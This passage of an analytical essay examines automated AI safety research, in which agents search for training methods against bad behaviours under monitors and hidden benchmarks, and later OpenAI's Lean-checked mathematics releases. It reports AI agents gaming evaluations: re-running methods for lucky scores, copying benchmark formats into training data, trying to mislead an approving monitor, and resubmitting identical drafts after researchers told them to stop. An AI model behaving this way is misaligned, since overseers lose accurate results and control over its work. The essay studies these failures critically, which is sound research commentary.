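2. *Code checks.* One monitor rejected code that used benchmark data, or that trained the model on text from the agent itself or from a larger model. This kept agents from teaching to the test or copying a better model's behaviour. Another monitor rejected code that didn't match the description. Any later edit to the code cancelled the approval.
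3. *Separate evaluator.* After about 30 minutes of training, the agent handed over the trained model, and another program tested it and returned only total scores. In the April study, agents had submitted lists of predictions. Submitting a model gave them much less chance to learn the answer to any particular question.
4. *Capability check.* The evaluator disqualified a method if the model had become significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Otherwise a method could make a model safer by making it useless.
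5. *Hidden benchmark.* The evaluator also had a test for each behaviour that the agents never saw and whose scores it never returned. The operating system blocked the agents from reading the data. A method that only fitted the visible benchmarks would be likely to fail here.
6. *Final audit.* The researchers took the leading methods for each behaviour and chose the one with the highest score on the hidden benchmark. Because that benchmark had now helped to pick the winner, they needed another test, and used an auditing tool called Petri that had played no part in the choice.

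In a Petri audit, one model invents awkward situations and talks to the model under test, and a second model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. On the hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

Scoring on several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other, where the model did worse than before training.

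### What the checks let through

The capability check was loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops passed the check because, with only 200 test prompts, a drop generally had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

The ten drops together are strong evidence of a real loss, though no single drop is. If the methods had no effect on this skill, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. That figure is rough, because the ten tests used the same prompts and some of the methods started from the same model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. Anthropic's summary of the August study is therefore too generous in reporting fixes that did not degrade capabilities. Chen and colleagues more accurately write that the check rules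 out a collapse.

In a separate experiment on a larger model, agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and the researchers had added a test of whether the model refused harmless requests. The method with the highest safety score, 48.0, failed that test, and the best acceptable method scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods that the checks rejected, 69 had made the model refuse too much. Without the test, the winning method would probably have made the model less helpful.

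The audit also raises doubts about how much better the top-ranked methods were than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different leaderboard positions for two behaviours, deception and prompt injection, using the Petri scale, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, a mid-ranked method achieved nearly all of the improvement that the audit could detect.

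The selection effect would produce this result if the winners beat middling methods mostly by luck. Real gains that the audit was too coarse to measure would look the same, and four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Lucky re-runs and the best of 150 scores

The agents produced 1,601 methods across all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues had models read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had run the same method again in the hope of a higher score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts copied the format of a benchmark into the training data, and eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals (some did more than one of these). Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already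 worked, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none won.

An honest search can inflate scores in the same way as deliberate re-runs. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues warn that its score is biased upwards for that reason. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which is plausible for a test with 200 questions, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. Real methods differ in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

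Freezing the descriptions doesn't remove this bias, because the agents could write a new one after every score. In a registered report, by contrast, the journal commits to one study before anyone knows the result. The frozen descriptions do provide a complete record, so a reader can see that the winner was one of about 150 candidates. The AI Scientist's finished papers would not have shown this.

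Arcadia Impact, a group that runs its own automated research, has found that re-runs can dominate a project. Its agents submit work to a hidden test and see their scores on a leaderboard. In one project, a researcher who knew the task well judged that the run had gone smoothly, but one agent had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in the hope of a lucky score.

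In another Arcadia project, language models graded agents' drafts of a blog post, and the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0. The agents discovered this almost immediately and began resubmitting identical drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, and the agents kept going when the researchers told them to stop. The task may have encouraged this, because it told the agents which conclusion to argue for. In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score at once. Since they could not raise their score any further, they devised harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods.

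Hiding the test questions is not enough if the proposer can repeatedly check its score. Arcadia's agents and those in the April study saw their scores on the hidden test, while those in the August study did not.

### People's ideas without a second try

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours to work out an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

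Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. Agents saw their scores and tried again, while people could not revise the ideas they submitted. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but some might have done so with a small adjustment.

Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. For deception, its chart compares the agents' best results, averaged over several runs (85% of the gap closed), with the average of six people's proposals (20%). According to the text, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so the best human proposal must have closed between 60% and just over 70% of the gap, depending on what "20% better" means.

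Another experiment in the August study tested human ideas over repeated attempts. Thirty runs began with an idea from one of the researchers, which the agents could improve or eventually abandon, and another 30 began without one. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need the researchers' ideas to do well at this task, but it is weak evidence that the ideas were poor, because all the agents also read a survey of the published research.

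### What the agents and their evaluators shared

The monitors that approved the code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If the model misunderstood a rule, it could break the rule as a researcher and approve the violation as a monitor. Different models would also have shared some errors. A monitor's mistake does limited damage because it can admit a forbidden method but doesn't set the method's score. The evaluator set the scores, using fixed rules for some benchmarks and language models as judges for others. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and graded the behaviour, so the final test also relied on a model from the same developer.

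The cheating monitor had a further weakness, because it relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning. The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating it found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

People chose the benchmarks and read samples of the questions and answers before accepting each one. The agents therefore had no say in what counted as deception or sycophancy, which is a useful separation. But nothing later in the process can correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, and agents can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. The hidden tests also varied in strength. For hallucination, the hidden benchmark was a different dataset, but for power seeking it was only unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising for.

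In the experiment closest to real use, Chen and colleagues did not keep a held-out audit. They had Claude Sonnet 5 look for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores as the target. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but the 65% was measured on the same test used to select the best attempt.

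The August report describes a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The April report goes further and concludes that the main bottleneck in such research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right for problems with a measurable outcome, but Anthropic acknowledges that most problems in its field are not this clear-cut.

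### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a stricter evaluator than any benchmark. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

A proof checker applies fixed rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what they hoped to show, and it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Checking the same proof again always gives the same result, so an agent can't get a false theorem accepted by resubmitting its proof. The selection effect can't make a false theorem pass either, because a proof that succeeds after a million failures is just as valid as one that succeeds at once.

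OpenAI has used Lean on a large scale. In August 2026 it published ten results on long-standing problems, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that all ten came with a Lean proof. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in these manuscripts had a Lean proof.

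For the other 58%, the number of attempts matters again. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 2% of the remaining 3,700. It will claim 374 solutions, and 74 of them, about a fifth, will be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help others estimate how often it is wrong.

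Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the first withdrawals, which Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* traces to a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and OpenAI also withdrew two related papers and revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

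Checking the rest by hand will be slow. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) describes two mathematicians who spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof found by another OpenAI model. If each family has one main result and each result takes as long to check, one person would need about 17 years of working time to check those without a Lean proof. Some of the papers may take longer because even specialists can't follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague couldn't understand one of the papers, though it was on a favourite problem.

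By late October, 719 manuscripts were still online, and Bañuelos wrote that nobody yet knew which were correct. Sutherland expects most to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the papers, but that the group has not endorsed the results.

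### What the formal statement says

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, and someone still has to check that this is the statement the author claims to have proved. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which has gone unproved for centuries, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a model's Lean version mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, the proof would be trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but it would be no evidence for Goldbach's conjecture.

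This is the same kind of mistake as the programmer's misreading of the free-delivery rule, where the test confirmed the wrong specification. A reader must also check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom or leave a step unproved. These checks take far less work than reading hundreds of pages of argument, but they require someone who understands the problem, and the model that wrote the statement should not do them.

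In September, OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as a written paper with a Lean version. In the most detailed independent check so far, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

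If Hansen is right, the theorem is probably true, but the paper's argument for it remains unchecked. That matters to mathematicians, who read a proof partly to learn a method they can use elsewhere. They could spend months studying the written argument, believing that a machine had verified it.

Outsiders cannot yet make even this comparison for OpenAI's next major claim. On 26 October the company announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it, and Hindustan Times reports that they want to be convinced it is correct before publishing it.
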